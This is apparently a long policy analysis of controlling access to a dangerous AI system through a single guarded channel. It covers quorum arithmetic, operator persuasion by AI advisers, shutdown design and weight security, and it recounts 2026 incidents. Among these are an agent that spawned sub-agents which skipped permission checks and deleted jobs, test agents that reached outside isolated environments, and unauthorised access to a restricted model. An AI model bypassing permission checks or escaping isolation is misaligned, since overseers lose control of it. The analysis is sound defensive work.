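A facility could replace its operators regularly so that nobody spends years with the system. The effect of one conversation fades over months, so time away should help. But new operators aren't necessarily more sceptical. Jones and colleagues found that people tended to rely heavily on an AI adviser from the start, and relied on it less only after they had seen it make mistakes. Rotation could replace an operator who has learned where the system goes wrong with one who hasn't, unless the facility keeps a record of past errors and makes newcomers study it.

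Pairing operators gives each exchange a second witness, who can notice a typing error or a missing paragraph. It probably helps less against persuasion if both operators read the same argument at the same time. The second person could instead stay out of the conversation and read the record afterwards. Jones and colleagues found that conversations with an AI persuaded people much more than a fixed hint did, but this may not mean that reading a record is safer. Their hint was a single line that presented one answer as correct, whether or not it was, while a record would contain all the arguments from the conversation. Quorum rules among the keyholders also depend on how far people who share the same influences can act as separate safeguards.

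Outside reviewers can provide the feedback that operators lack. Armstrong proposed asking the oracle only questions that people could solve themselves, given enough time, and checking a random sample of perhaps a thousand answers. Reviewers have to choose the sample after the oracle has answered, so that it can't behave better on the answers they will check. If all thousand are correct, the true error rate is very likely below 0.3%. This check works well against a system that is often wrong, but it could easily miss one that lies rarely and at the right moment. If one answer in ten thousand is a lie, the sample has less than a 10% chance of including one. The method also excludes the questions that people can't solve, which may be the main reason for building the facility.

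The facility could also test its operators by slipping in answers with known errors and rewarding whoever catches them. This would give operators the feedback and incentive that helped people in the experiments.

All of these measures let more people see the system's replies. Having two operators at a time and replacing them every six months means forty operators in ten years, not counting reviewers. Each of these people could leak a reply or be influenced by the system. This hardly matters for a ranking of vaccine designs, so the facility can allow many readers. But even one extra reader is a risk when a reply explains how to make a pathogen, so the most dangerous replies are likely to get the least outside checking.

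## How many people should have to agree

The founders of the example facility must decide how many of its five keyholders have to agree before anyone gets access or restarts the system. If any one keyholder can authorise an action, the facility can keep working when the other four are unavailable, but if all five must agree, each has a veto. A quorum rule lets an action go ahead when at least k of the n keyholders approve, with k usually set between these extremes.

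Keyholders can wrongly approve a request, such as one from somebody who wants a weapon, or wrongly refuse one, such as the health ministry's. A wrongful refusal can happen because they misjudge the request or because too few of them turn up. Raising the quorum makes wrongful approvals rarer and wrongful refusals more common.

### The arithmetic of a quorum

Suppose the keyholders judge independently and each approves a request with probability p. The chance that at least k of the n approve is

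P = Σ (from j = k to n) C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j)

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j people out of n. Each term is the chance that exactly j keyholders approve.

Suppose each of the five keyholders independently approves 5% of bad requests and refuses, or is absent for, 10% of good ones. If three of the five must approve, the chance that a bad request passes is 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵, or about 0.12%. A good request fails if three or more keyholders refuse it or are absent, which happens about 0.86% of the time.

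| Approvals needed | Wrongful approval | Wrongful refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 22.6% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.86% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 41% |

Requiring only one of the five keyholders to approve works badly, and so does requiring all five. When one approval is enough, more than a fifth of bad requests get through, even though each keyholder catches 95% of them. When all five must agree, four in ten good requests fail, even though each keyholder is present and right 90% of the time.

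### Which error costs more

The economists Sah and Stiglitz developed the theory behind this table for companies choosing projects. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) analyses how an organisation's structure combines the errors of people who sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones. It compares two extremes. In a polyarchy, a project goes ahead as soon as any one unit accepts it. In a hierarchy, each level passes a project upward only if it approves, so every level must agree. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) adds committees with any quorum in between, using the formula above.

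They found that the best quorum depends on how common bad projects are and on how much a bad one costs compared with what a good one earns. The worse the projects on offer, the larger the quorum should be. A simple majority is best in the special case where members make both errors equally often and the average project breaks even.

The same reasoning gives rough limits for the example facility. Suppose one request in a hundred is bad. At the invented error rates, three-of-five is the best rule if the harm from approving a bad request is between about 40 and 6,400 times the benefit of approving a good one. Above that, four should have to agree. Unanimity is best only if the harm is more than about a million times the benefit. A ranking of vaccine designs probably doesn't need such a strict rule, but a request that could reveal how to make a pathogen might.

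The founders could therefore set a different quorum for each kind of action. Shutdown is a good candidate for a low quorum, since a needless shutdown may waste a day's work, while failing to shut down when necessary could be disastrous. Restarting the system should then require more people, or the first keyholder who disagreed could immediately undo the shutdown. But if one person can shut the system down, a nervous keyholder could stop the facility every week.

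Sah and Stiglitz also counted how much of the members' time each arrangement uses. In a committee everyone examines every project, whereas in a hierarchy the examination ends at the first refusal. If the five keyholders considered requests in turn and all had to agree, an average of only 1.05 of them would examine each bad request, because the first would nearly always refuse it. An average of 4.1 would examine each good request. But asking people in turn is slower than asking them all at once, and it mostly delays good requests.

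The model assumes that all members want the same thing and differ only in what they believe about a project, so the founders can't use it to decide what to do about a keyholder who wants the weapon.

### The unilateralist's curse

Letting any one person decide can go wrong even when everyone means well. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe a situation in which any of several people can start a project that affects everybody, even if the others object. All of them care only about the common good, and the result would be the same whoever acted. Each person makes an imperfect estimate of the project's value and goes ahead if the estimate is positive, so the most optimistic person's estimate decides whether the project happens. Errors tend to cancel out in an average, but the highest estimate tends to be too high,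 and its error tends to grow with the number of people.

One of their examples is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. Many people could have done it. In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin, who thought a few rabbits would do little harm, imported a dozen or two. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

In the mathematical version, each person's estimate is the true value plus a random error, drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. If the project's true value is −1, a person acting alone would mistakenly go ahead 16% of the time. If five people can each act alone, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 58%. If a majority of the five had to agree, the chance would be about 3%.

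The reverse problem arises when each person can block a project, because the person with the most pessimistic estimate then decides. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution, though they accept that some vetoes reflect national interests more than honest disagreement. A five-of-five rule would likewise let any one person at the example facility block a project.

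"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" suggests three ways to avoid the curse. People can share their information before deciding. They can allow for the likelihood that whoever is keenest has overestimated the project's value, and act only when it looks clearly good. Or they can defer to the group's decision even if they still disagree with it, for instance by holding a vote. A quorum rule enforces this last remedy, so it works even if the keyholders don't know about the curse.

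*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, an online essay, objects that the central result depends on people being irrational, because rational people would allow for the curse. Bostrom and colleagues had made much the same point, but doubted that real people could do the necessary calculation. Keyholders are better placed than most to do it, since they know how many of them there are. But a required number of approvals is easier for outsiders to verify, because they can count approvals but can't check whether a keyholder was suitably cautious.

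Another objection is that, as Bostrom and colleagues concede, people who defied their contemporaries brought about much of what we now regard as progress. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, would probably have lost a vote among the people able to leak them. Bostrom and colleagues answer that we may remember the successes better than the failures, and that people in the past may have been too deferential for other reasons, which the curse partly offset. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, another online essay, replies that the pressure to conform is still strong, and adds examples such as Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis, and Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape slavery.

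These examples are a good reason to let a keyholder report wrongdoing without three signatures, but a much weaker reason to let one keyholder admit an applicant whom the other four have refused. The second essay makes an exception for areas that justify particular caution, such as weapons technology.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepted the argument but thought that existing institutions often deal with the problem. For example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials exist to catch the dangers. He thought the curse mattered most for rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and counted future AI as all three. In the example facility, access requests also have a later check, because a reviewer reads the answer before it leaves. A restart has no such check,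 which is a reason to require a higher quorum for it.

### When all five make the same mistake

The table assumes that one keyholder's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Suppose instead there is a 1% chance that a single influence leads all five to approve a bad request. Under three-of-five, the chance of a wrongful approval becomes 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00116, or about 1.1%, almost ten times as high as before.

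Requiring unanimity would lower it only to 1.0%, and 41% of good requests would still fail. Hiring two more keyholders and requiring four of seven to agree would also leave it at about 1.0%, if the same influence swayed the new keyholders too. In *Fallibility in Human Organizations*, Sah (1991) mentions an engineering theorem that a completely reliable system can be built from enough unreliable parts. He dismisses it as a guide to organisations because it requires infinitely many parts, at infinite cost. Even infinitely many keyholders wouldn't help if one influence could sway them all.

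Five keyholders who share an employer, a briefing and an AI adviser aren't independent. If the director can end all their careers, they have the same reason to give him the answer he wants. If the briefing leaves out that an applicant's laboratory has lost its licence, all five will decide without knowing it. An AI adviser that misreads a request can give all five the same persuasive argument for approving it, and people readily follow an adviser that has been right before.

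Bostrom and colleagues say that a majority vote tends to reduce bias if people's individual biases are at least partly independent. One reader of *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* described an extreme case in which 90% of a population take their opinions from the same guru, so a majority vote only measures what the guru thinks.

A shared influence may sway only some keyholders, some of the time. Suppose the AI adviser wrongly recommends approving 2% of bad requests, and each of the five keyholders follows a wrong recommendation half the time, independently of the others. Three or more will follow it in half of those cases, so the chance of a wrongful approval is again about 1.1%. Requiring unanimity does help here, because all five would follow a wrong recommendation only about 3% of the time, which cuts the chance of a wrongful approval to 0.06%. To choose a rule, the founders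 would need to know how strong the influence was, and they are unlikely to learn that before something goes wrong.

The way keyholders are appointed can also make them more likely to err together. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems*, found that the quality of managers varies more over time when appointments are more centralised. If one careless minister appoints all five keyholders, all five could be careless.

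Giving the keys to different institutions would help with some of this. The keyholders could also get separate briefings and write down their verdicts before they talk. Discussion can help because one keyholder may know about the lost licence, but the first confident speaker can sway everyone else. Recording the early verdicts would at least show whether all five keyholders reached the same conclusion independently or four of them followed the fifth.

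Absences can coincide too, as when a flu outbreak or a cancelled flight keeps several keyholders away. If there is a 1% chance that all five are missing, wrongful refusals under three-of-five roughly double, to 1.8%. Even the rule that needs only one approval would then fail about 1% of the time.

### Two-person control of nuclear weapons

The best-known working rule of this kind requires two people. The stated purpose of the US Air Force's *Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)* (2013) was to prevent a lone individual from performing an incorrect act or unauthorised procedure on a nuclear weapon or certain critical parts. The Air Force later replaced the instruction but kept the rule. Its safety rules for bombers, *AFI 91-111* (2024), still require at least two authorised people during any operation involving a nuclear weapon, unless a specific safety rule allows otherwise.

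The second person must be able to check what the first is doing. The US Air Force's rules for land-based missiles require both people to know enough about the task to notice an incorrect or unauthorised step, and to pass a programme that screens personnel for reliability. Sometimes the equipment enforces the rule. *Two-man rule* (Wellerstein, 2018) cites the Titan II missile, which launched only if two keys were turned at the same time, in switches too far apart for one person to reach both.

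The US Air Force allows some exceptions to the rule. On a team of more than two, one person may go to the lavatory unobserved if they can't reach a weapon or critical part from there and the others know where that person is. The rule also doesn't apply in an emergency that immediately threatens people's safety or the weapon's security.

Two-person control protects against one person's slip, theft or sabotage. It offers little protection if both people are conspiring or both learned the same wrong procedure. It also isn't meant to stop a bad order from above. The US Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020) requires measures against deliberately arming or launching a weapon except under emergency war orders or at the direction of competent authority. The two people at the switches therefore check each other, while somebody else decides whether to launch. Likewise, two guards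 at the facility's terminal room could stop an intruder, but they couldn't stop a director from making a terrible request that was properly signed.

### The keys to the internet's root zone

The domain name system, the internet's directory, turns names such as example.org into numerical addresses. Digital signatures let a computer check that nobody has altered an entry, and the chain of trust behind those signatures starts with one secret key for the root zone, the directory's top level. Someone who secretly copied that key could forge entries that computers around the world would accept as genuine.

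The key is kept inside a tamper-resistant device in a guarded facility. IANA, the body that coordinates the internet's names and numbers, requires three of seven "Crypto Officers" to activate the device under its *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025). The officers must come from separate organisations that are independent of the three that manage the root zone. Enough of them must stay while the device is active.

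The officers meet at a scheduled key ceremony. *Trusted Community Representative Roles* explains that each officer brings the key that opens a safe deposit box holding the credentials for the device, watches the proceedings and reports back to the internet community. *DNSSEC Information* lists the sixty-second ceremony for 12 August 2026, to sign the keys for the last quarter of that year.

IANA uses a stricter quorum, five of seven, for the key that protects the backups. It divides this key by secret sharing, a mathematical method that lets a chosen number of people rebuild a secret while any smaller group learns nothing about it. The simplest version hides a number as the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and gives each person one point on the line. Any two points fix the line and reveal the number, but one point alone is consistent with every possible number. A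 five-of-seven rule uses a curve that takes five points to fix, and gives one point to each of seven people. IANA's shareholders come from separate organisations and must prove once a year that they still have their shares. They can still rebuild the key if two shares are lost, but not if three are.

The three-of-seven quorum suits signing, which has to happen on schedule, so absences matter a great deal. The five-of-seven quorum suits rebuilding the backup key, because people should rarely need to do this and a thief who managed it would have gone a long way towards copying the root key. At the invented rates for the example facility, three-of-seven would approve 0.38% of bad actions and block 0.02% of good ones. Five-of-seven would approve only 0.0006% of bad actions, but would block 2.6% of good ones.

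IANA also weighs the two errors differently. Its *Emergency KSK Rollover Plan* classes a lost or compromised key as a high-level incident, and a failure to hold a ceremony on time because officers are absent as a medium-level one. If officers can't attend, its *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) tells the operator to reschedule or have them send in their physical keys. If there is no time for that, the operator films the event and drills open the safe deposit box.

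The operator can therefore act without the officers, but is supposed to leave evidence. The quorum protects mainly against secret use of the key, and much less against an operator who openly breaks the rules and claims an emergency. The same would be true of the example facility if its director could override the keyholders whenever too few of them turned up. A director who wanted to get around them could arrange for too few to attend.

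### Rare acts and constant questions

Both systems guard acts defined in advance, so a second person can compare what is happening with what should happen. The root key may sign only the root zone's set of keys, or itself to prove that the operator has it. Participants compare a short fingerprint of the file to confirm that they are signing the right one. The Air Force expects crews to carry out certain nuclear procedures exactly as written.

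A keyholder who reads a question for an AI has no such script. The health ministry's question about a virus might look almost the same as one from somebody who wants to spread it. The keyholders also approve the question before the AI answers it, and the answer may be the dangerous part. They could vote again before the answer leaves the building, but then all five would have to read it, including the parts that as few people as possible should see.

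More requests leave less time to review each one and create more chances to approve a bad one. Suppose the facility receives 200 requests a week and all five keyholders consider each one. If they did nothing else for five eight-hour days, they would have 12 minutes per request. If one request in a hundred is bad, about 104 bad ones would arrive each year. At the three-of-five error rate for independent keyholders, they would wrongly approve about one every eight years. With a 1% chance of a shared mistake on each bad request, they would approve about one a year. They would probably also be more careless on their fortieth request of the day than on their first.

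The keyholders could instead approve an applicant and a purpose, and let an operator handle the individual questions. This would make the work manageable. But once the health ministry had permission to ask about vaccines, one operator would decide whether each new question still concerned vaccines. Someone could also split a dangerous request into several questions that each look harmless, so a person who saw only one would have no reason to refuse it.

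Another possibility is to send routine questions to one keyholder and dangerous ones to all five. Somebody then has to sort them, and if one person does this alone, any dangerous question they mark as routine needs only one approval, whatever quorum the founders chose for dangerous ones.

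## How a single channel fails

A single point of failure is a part whose failure stops or compromises the whole system. A single channel is a single point of failure by design, because its founders close every other route that could take over if it failed. The example facility's quorum rule governs only the requests that reach its keyholders, so it doesn't help if the building burns down, and it doesn't stop a thief who never makes a request.

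### Four failures

The channel may be unavailable. A fire or a bad software update can stop the computers, a strike can leave the terminal room unstaffed, and a government can order access shut off, as happened in June 2026. The health ministry's question about vaccines then has to wait. Everyone notices an outage, and most outages end, but one that destroyed the only copy of the model weights would last until somebody trained the model again.

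A single channel can fail if an outsider breaks in. An intruder who reaches a terminal can ask dangerous questions until a guard notices, and keeps only the answers. Copying the weights is worse, because the intruder can then keep asking questions on other computers for years without review, and the facility cannot undo the theft.

An insider may leak or copy the weights without breaking in. Suppose each employee with access to the weights has a 0.1% chance per year of copying them, whether for money, out of conviction or under threat. With 50 such employees, the chance that at least one does so in a year is about 4.9%. With 500, it is 39%. If nobody can reach the weights without a colleague's approval, a thief needs an accomplice, and the chance that 50 employees include two willing thieves in the same year is only about 0.1%. As with the keyholders' errors, the real figure is higher if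 the two thieves' decisions aren't independent, for instance because one spy agency is recruiting both. It is also higher if a thief can trick an honest colleague into approving.

Finally, there may be a second route to the system that nobody has noticed, such as a forgotten maintenance link or a test copy on a researcher's machine. The guards and the log cover only the official channel, so the guards can do their work perfectly and the log can show nothing wrong even if someone uses the other route.

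A minor accident at Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, shows how such a gap comes to light. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's own account, describes an employee whose AI use nobody was logging. The employee gave an open-ended task to an agent, an AI program that carries out a task by itself, on a computer cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start further agents that skipped the permission checks, and one of them deleted many other jobs. People found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic thinks that agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this.

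In 2026, AI agents being tested in supposedly isolated environments also reached outside systems. A letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, notes that the earliest of its cases went undetected for about three months.

### One site or three

Suppose a site has a 2% chance of a breach each year and is down 1% of the time, or about three and a half days a year. The founders could build one such site, or three under the same access authority, each with its own copy of the model. If the three sites are independent, the chance of at least one breach in a year is 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9%. All three are down together 0.01³ of the time, which is one part in a million, or about 32 seconds a year.

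Using three sites instead of one makes theft more likely, because a thief can copy the weights from any of them. It also makes a complete outage far less likely, since the ministry needs only one working site. The choice depends on how much harm each failure would do. Let B be the harm from a breach and D the harm from a whole year without the system. The expected harm per year is 0.02B + 0.01D with one site, and 0.059B plus almost nothing from outages with three. Leaving aside the cost of the buildings, one site is better if B is more than about a quarter of D. That is probably the case if a breach could lead to an engineered pandemic. For a less dangerous system that a country's hospitals rely on every day, three sites could easily be better.

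The sites are unlikely to be independent, though. They may run the same software, share technicians or buy from the same supplier. Suppose half of each site's risk of a breach comes from a supplier that serves all three, and a tenth of its downtime comes from software they share.

| Arrangement | At least one breach in a year | Time with every site down |
|---|---|---|
| One site | 2% | 1% |
| Three independent sites | 5.9% | 0.0001% |
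| Three sites with these shared causes | 3.9% | 0.1% |
| Three sites with every cause shared | 2% | 1% |

Sharing moves both figures back towards those for one site. The time with every site down rises a thousandfold, to about nine hours a year. The chance of at least one breach falls, because some breaches that would have happened separately now happen together.

That fall helps little against an attacker who wants to destroy the system, because a saboteur has to breach all three sites to leave the country without it. The chance of three breaches in the same year is about eight in a million if the sites are independent, but about 1% if they share the supplier. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes the general point that failures of essential institutions may become correlated when those institutions depend on shared models or infrastructure.

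A breach can also cause an outage. If staff at one site discover that a thief has used a flaw in the shared software, the other two sites may have to close until someone fixes it. An encrypted backup in a vault protects against permanent loss without adding another terminal room to guard. But it takes time to start up, and it gives thieves a second copy to look for.

### The unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview

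On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company did not release it to the public. Selected organisations could use it through Project Glasswing, a programme meant to let them repair their systems before attackers had anything similar. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and mentions about 40 other organisations.

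Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day of the announcement. The story relied on documents and on one person, who asked not to be named for fear of reprisal. That person also supplied screenshots and a live demonstration, which are good evidence that the group had access but can't confirm everything else the person said.

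Other outlets repeated Bloomberg's account of how the group got in. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), one member of the forum worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. The group found the model by combining this member's credentials with details from a data breach at Mercor, an AI recruiting and training startup. The Next Web adds that the group apparently guessed the model's web address from the pattern of Anthropic's other addresses. Bloomberg's source said the group had also reached other unreleased Anthropic models and wasn't using Mythos for cybersecurity work, reportedly to avoid being noticed.

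Anthropic confirmed much less at first. CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* reports that on 22 April the company said it was investigating a claim of unauthorised access through one of its suppliers. The company said it had found no breach outside the supplier's environment and no damage to its own systems.

According to the August report that ai.rud.is examined, contractors at data-labelling firms, whose workers produce and rate examples for training AI, exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform in April. This gave them an API key, a code that lets software use a model. The key gave them access to several models, including about two weeks of access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and said that nobody had reached the weights or customers' data.

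This is probably the incident that Bloomberg reported, since the month, the model, the length of time and the route through a supplier all match, but ai.rud.is does not connect the two. The accounts of the method differ. The group could have used both a guessed address and a stolen key, but no public source says it did. Sources also disagree about when the access ended. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, cited Bloomberg and wrote on 23 April that the group still had access. If Anthropic learned of the problem from Bloomberg's story or earlier, that claim must already have been out of date. The claims about other unreleased models and the group's intentions still depend on Bloomberg's anonymous source.

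The Mythos Preview incident shows how a list of approved users can leave out people who have access. Anthropic chose about 50 organisations with some care, but the group got in through a contractor whose access didn't depend on that choice. The people who test and label a model's output often need to use it before any customer does, so a published list of customers doesn't cover everyone who can reach the model. The incident is only a partial comparison for the example facility, because Mythos Preview was a restricted release and a guessed web address would have been useless against a facility with no link to the internet.

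Approving an organisation may also mean giving access to many people. David Lindner, head of information security at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access, and that this made a leak nearly inevitable. Even a tiny risk per person adds up to a large one across thousands of people.

Lindner went further and said China must already have gained access. Daring Fireball's *Unauthorized Users in Discord Group Had Weekslong Access to Anthropic's Supposedly-Super-Dangerous Claude* (2026) asks why anyone should assume foreign intelligence agencies don't have access too. Neither offers evidence of foreign access. But amateurs apparently used the model for two weeks before Anthropic knew, so failing to detect a more careful intruder would be weak evidence that there wasn't one.

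The example facility would also need contractors to repair the cooling, replace disks and write software. The director could make them work inside the building, with an employee watching. That would close the route through a contractor's own computers, but it would bring more strangers into the building. The employee also might not understand the work well enough to notice a wrong step.

### How well anyone can guard such a site

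RAND's 2024 report on securing AI model weights defined five levels of protection by the attackers each could probably stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 2 professional hackers who take easy opportunities, level 3 criminal gangs and insiders, and level 4 the ordinary operations of the most capable states. The SL5 draft aims for level 5.

Nothing public suggests that anyone has reached level 5 since 2024, and no government has said that it has built such a site for frontier AI. Blockchain News (2026) reports that when Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026, it cited RAND's view that level 5 was "currently not possible".

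Anthropic uses its own scale and has published more than most about its position on it. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the stronger measures against the theft of weights that the company introduced with its model Claude Opus 4. In the same month, Anthropic changed a footnote so that the standard excluded sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state. Previously, it had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised.

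According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's August 2026 report still leaves sophisticated insiders and the most capable state hackers out of scope, and says that no frontier developer can yet stop them. This is easier to believe about Anthropic than about its rivals, because a company has little reason to exaggerate its own weakness but an obvious reason to say that its rivals are no better. The report lists ten protections, including two-person approval for access to weights and a limit on how fast data can leave. It acknowledges limitations in six of them, but the public version hides what the limitations are and which protections they affect.

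Anthropic expects more attempts to steal model weights, partly because theft becomes more attractive as developers close off legitimate access. Locking a model down to a single channel closes all the other legitimate ways to reach it at once, so its weights need better protection than those of a model offered as an ordinary service.

Some developers are trying to improve their security. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that Anthropic's 2026 policy recommends that the whole industry protect itself against insiders, up to and including the chief executive, and cites RAND's security level 4. In October, Anthropic recorded that it had built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security practices. A prototype can show staff what working under those practices would be like, but it isn't evidence that the site would withstand an attack by a state.

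For *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) interviewed more than 100 specialists, including AI researchers, intelligence professionals and former special forces operators. They concluded that China had almost certainly penetrated every leading US AI company. In an earlier investigation, insiders had told them that states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. Harris and Harris also warn that China's ruling party recruits sources through family and financial ties, including among US citizens.

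Harris and Harris worry about suppliers as much as about staff. US data centres rely on Chinese manufacturers for key components, many of which could be altered for spying or sabotage, and most of the work of making AI chips happens in Taiwan. Harris and Harris think moving this production to the United States would take years. Lockdown protects against only part of the problem. An air gap makes it difficult for a component that spies on the example facility to send information out, but one built to break on a certain date doesn't have to send anything.

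Harris and Harris openly advocate for the United States to build and control superintelligence, AI much more capable than people at every task, and they want any national project to help disrupt similar projects in rival countries. A bleak picture of private companies' security helps their case. Many of their sources are anonymous, and they removed parts of the text before publication. The public cases they cite include a former Google engineer who passed AI trade secrets to Chinese firms and Chinese hackers who obtained a Microsoft key that opened sensitive data. These cases show that spies are trying and sometimes succeed, but none is a confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights.

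In one scenario, a US company comes close to superintelligence, and China copies what it needs, quietly sabotages the company's further work and finishes the job at home. This would be especially bad for a single channel. If the US had only one site, China could end up with a working system while the US had none.

An incident in October 2026 supports the concern about suppliers. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* describes how Cathedral, a US cybersecurity startup, broke into some of Anthropic's business systems. Its human researchers tried for a few days and failed, but its AI agents then got in within 12 hours by using flaws in other companies' business software. Anthropic said its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that the intruders hadn't reached the source code or the weights.

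Cathedral said its agents had found salaries, job offers and internal messages, but Big Bang News' *Hackeo a Anthropic* (2026) notes that Anthropic did not confirm this list. If the list is accurate, a spy could learn from such records who works on the best models and who is unhappy with their pay, without accessing the weights. The same article mentions an FBI investigation of an engineer accused of recording OpenAI's internal meetings with a hidden device. Whether or not the accusation is true, a limit on outgoing data wouldn't stop that kind of leak.

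### Failing closed and failing open

Locks, filters and power supplies break, so the founders have to decide in advance what should happen when they do. A part that fails closed blocks all access when it breaks, while one that fails open leaves access unguarded. A bank vault should stay locked in a power cut and a fire exit should open, so one building may need both kinds of lock.

Emergencies can cause faults, so a channel that fails closed may block questions to the AI when they are most urgent, even though failing closed seems the obvious choice. An epidemic that makes the health ministry desperate for a vaccine, for example, may also keep most of the keyholders at home. Suppose the facility has a fault on 1% of days, and on one day in a thousand there is an emergency in which only the AI can help. If faults and emergencies are independent, they coincide about once in 270 years, but if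 there is a 20% chance of a fault during an emergency, they coincide about once every 14 years.

An attacker can deliberately make a power failure coincide with an emergency. Somebody who plans to release a virus could cut the site's power first, and a facility that fails closed would then lock out the people trying to respond. If the facility fails open, the attacker can cut the power to get in.

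Another disadvantage of failing open is that nobody may notice. According to ai.rud.is's account of the August 2026 report, Anthropic ran all traffic from the suppliers who collect human feedback without the filters that block dangerous biological requests from May 2025 to April 2026. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have caught. During that time, about 50,000 people, vetted only by the suppliers, had some 133 million exchanges with the models.

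Anthropic searched the exchanges it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse. The filter was missing for eleven months because of a wrong setting, not a broken part, but the effect was the same as failing open. If the fault had blocked every request, the suppliers would probably have complained the same day, but honest users have no reason to complain about a missing filter.

Shutdown needs separate treatment, because blocking access doesn't stop the system. If the doors lock and the terminals go dead while the computers keep running, the facility has failed closed, and the people who could turn the system off may be locked out. This matters little if the AI really can only answer questions, but even a short delay may matter if it is running experiments or has a route out that nobody has noticed.

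A shutdown switch should therefore not depend on the same doors, power supply or quorum as the terminal room. The founders could also set the computers to stop unless somebody reauthorizes them every few hours, much as some trains brake when the driver lets go of a handle. The system would then shut down if a disaster killed or cut off the staff. But if hospitals had come to depend on the system, the shutdown could be a second disaster, and an attacker could cause it just by keeping the staff from reauthorizing the computers.

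The founders might decide that questions fail closed, the system fails off, and an emergency procedure lets a few urgent requests through. For example, two of the five keyholders could approve questions on an agreed list from a ministry that already has approval, for no more than 48 hours. At the invented error rates used for the quorum rules, this would let through about twenty times as many bad requests as the normal three-of-five rule. That may be acceptable for two days in a decade, provided the director can't declare an emergency at will.

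## Who has the authority to grant or cut access

The founders of the example facility can decide how many keyholders must agree and what should happen in a power cut, but someone outside the facility may be able to overrule them in writing. One body may own the model, another may run the facility, and a third may have the legal power to give the operator orders.

In the example facility, the government holds all three positions. Suppose instead that a company trained the model and still owns it, an agency runs the site under a contract with the company, and the trade ministry can ban the use of dangerous technology. The company can end the contract or withhold its next model. The agency can lock the terminal room immediately. The trade ministry can't lock the room itself, but it can fine or prosecute the people who can. Only the agency can directly cut off access, so the other two have to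 persuade or force it to act. If they disagree, the one that can impose the most serious consequences for refusal will probably prevail.

In 2026 the US government, Anthropic and OpenAI publicly worked out who could decide on access to the two companies' newest AI models. People reached these models over the internet, not through a single channel.

### When the companies chose their users

At first, each developer decided who could use its model. Anthropic owned Claude Mythos Preview, ran the service and picked the roughly 50 organisations that could use it through Project Glasswing. According to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, OpenAI had a similar programme, called Daybreak, for its own cybersecurity model. Private companies can generally choose their customers, so a hospital that wanted to check its software but was on neither list could do little except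 ask again.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes two versions of a newer model that the company released on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, available only to a small number of trusted Glasswing partners for defending computer systems. Much of the difference came from classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block requests that look like dangerous hacking. A classifier does the job of the reviewer in the example facility. Anthropic therefore decided how much of the model each user got, as well as who could use it.

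### The executive order of 2 June

The US government had the legal power to intervene in decisions about access, but had mostly not used it. Semafor reports that the Trump administration began by removing Biden-era rules that required safety reviews of frontier models. Mythos Preview changed the administration's attitude. In May, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their powerful models, and that AI companies were cooperating partly to avoid harsher measures.

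On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which gave officials 60 days to set up classified tests of how well AI models can hack and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use the tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer that joined the framework could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners got it, and would work with the government to select those partners. According to the Miami Herald, an earlier version had a 90-day window.

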